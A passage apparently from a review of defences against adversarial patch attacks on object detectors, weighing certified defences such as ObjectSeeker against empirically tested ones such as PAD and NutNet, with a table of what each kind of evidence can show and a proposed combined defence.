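Zheng and colleagues criticise certified defences for strict assumptions about the size and number of patches. In *Position*, a paper about certified robustness in general, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) worry that someone who hears that a model is certifiably robust may see no need for other security measures, although the certificate covers only one kind of attack. Their argument mainly concerns classifiers and small changes to the whole image, but it applies just as well to a buyer who hears "58.9% certified" and doesn't ask how many patches the guarantee covers.

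Xiang and colleagues give the standard reply that a stronger adaptive attack could overturn the results of any defence that lacks a proof. Cullen and colleagues largely agree. They describe uncertified defences as rarely more than the best response to particular attacks, and they want better certificates rather than a return to testing alone.

Both objections are sound. How much each matters to someone choosing a defence today depends on the attacker. A person who downloads a published patch and prints it is a realistic threat, and the test results support choosing PAD or NutNet over ObjectSeeker against that attacker. They don't show that PAD is more robust in general, because its score against any one attack is only an upper limit on its score against the worst patch of that kind, and no proof gives a lower limit above zero.

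| Claim | What certification contributes | What tests contribute |
|---|---|---|
| No single 1% far patch can hide this object | Can prove it | Can only disprove it |
| The defence handles patches that are already in circulation | Covers those that lie in R | Measure it directly |
| Boxes remain accurate and false boxes rare during an attack | A limit on box accuracy for some far-patch cases, and none on false boxes | Necessary |
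| The detector is robust enough for a particular street | A minimum for the patches in R | Necessary for several patches, larger patches and appearing attacks |

The last claim needs evidence from both certification and attacks, even if certified recall is high. A tester would have to certify the detector against the patches that seem most likely, then attack it with other patches, using adaptive attacks wherever possible.

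A defender could also combine the two kinds of defence by taking *ObjectSeeker*'s base boxes from a copy of the image that NutNet or PAD has cleaned, while still taking the masked images from the original. Every certificate would remain valid, because the proof for *ObjectSeeker* holds even if the attacker controls every base box. The cleaning step might recover people when the attack lies outside R, and if PAD blacked out a real pedestrian by mistake, the masked images could often restore the detection. Cleaning with NutNet would add less than a tenth of a second per image, but none of these papers tests the combination.
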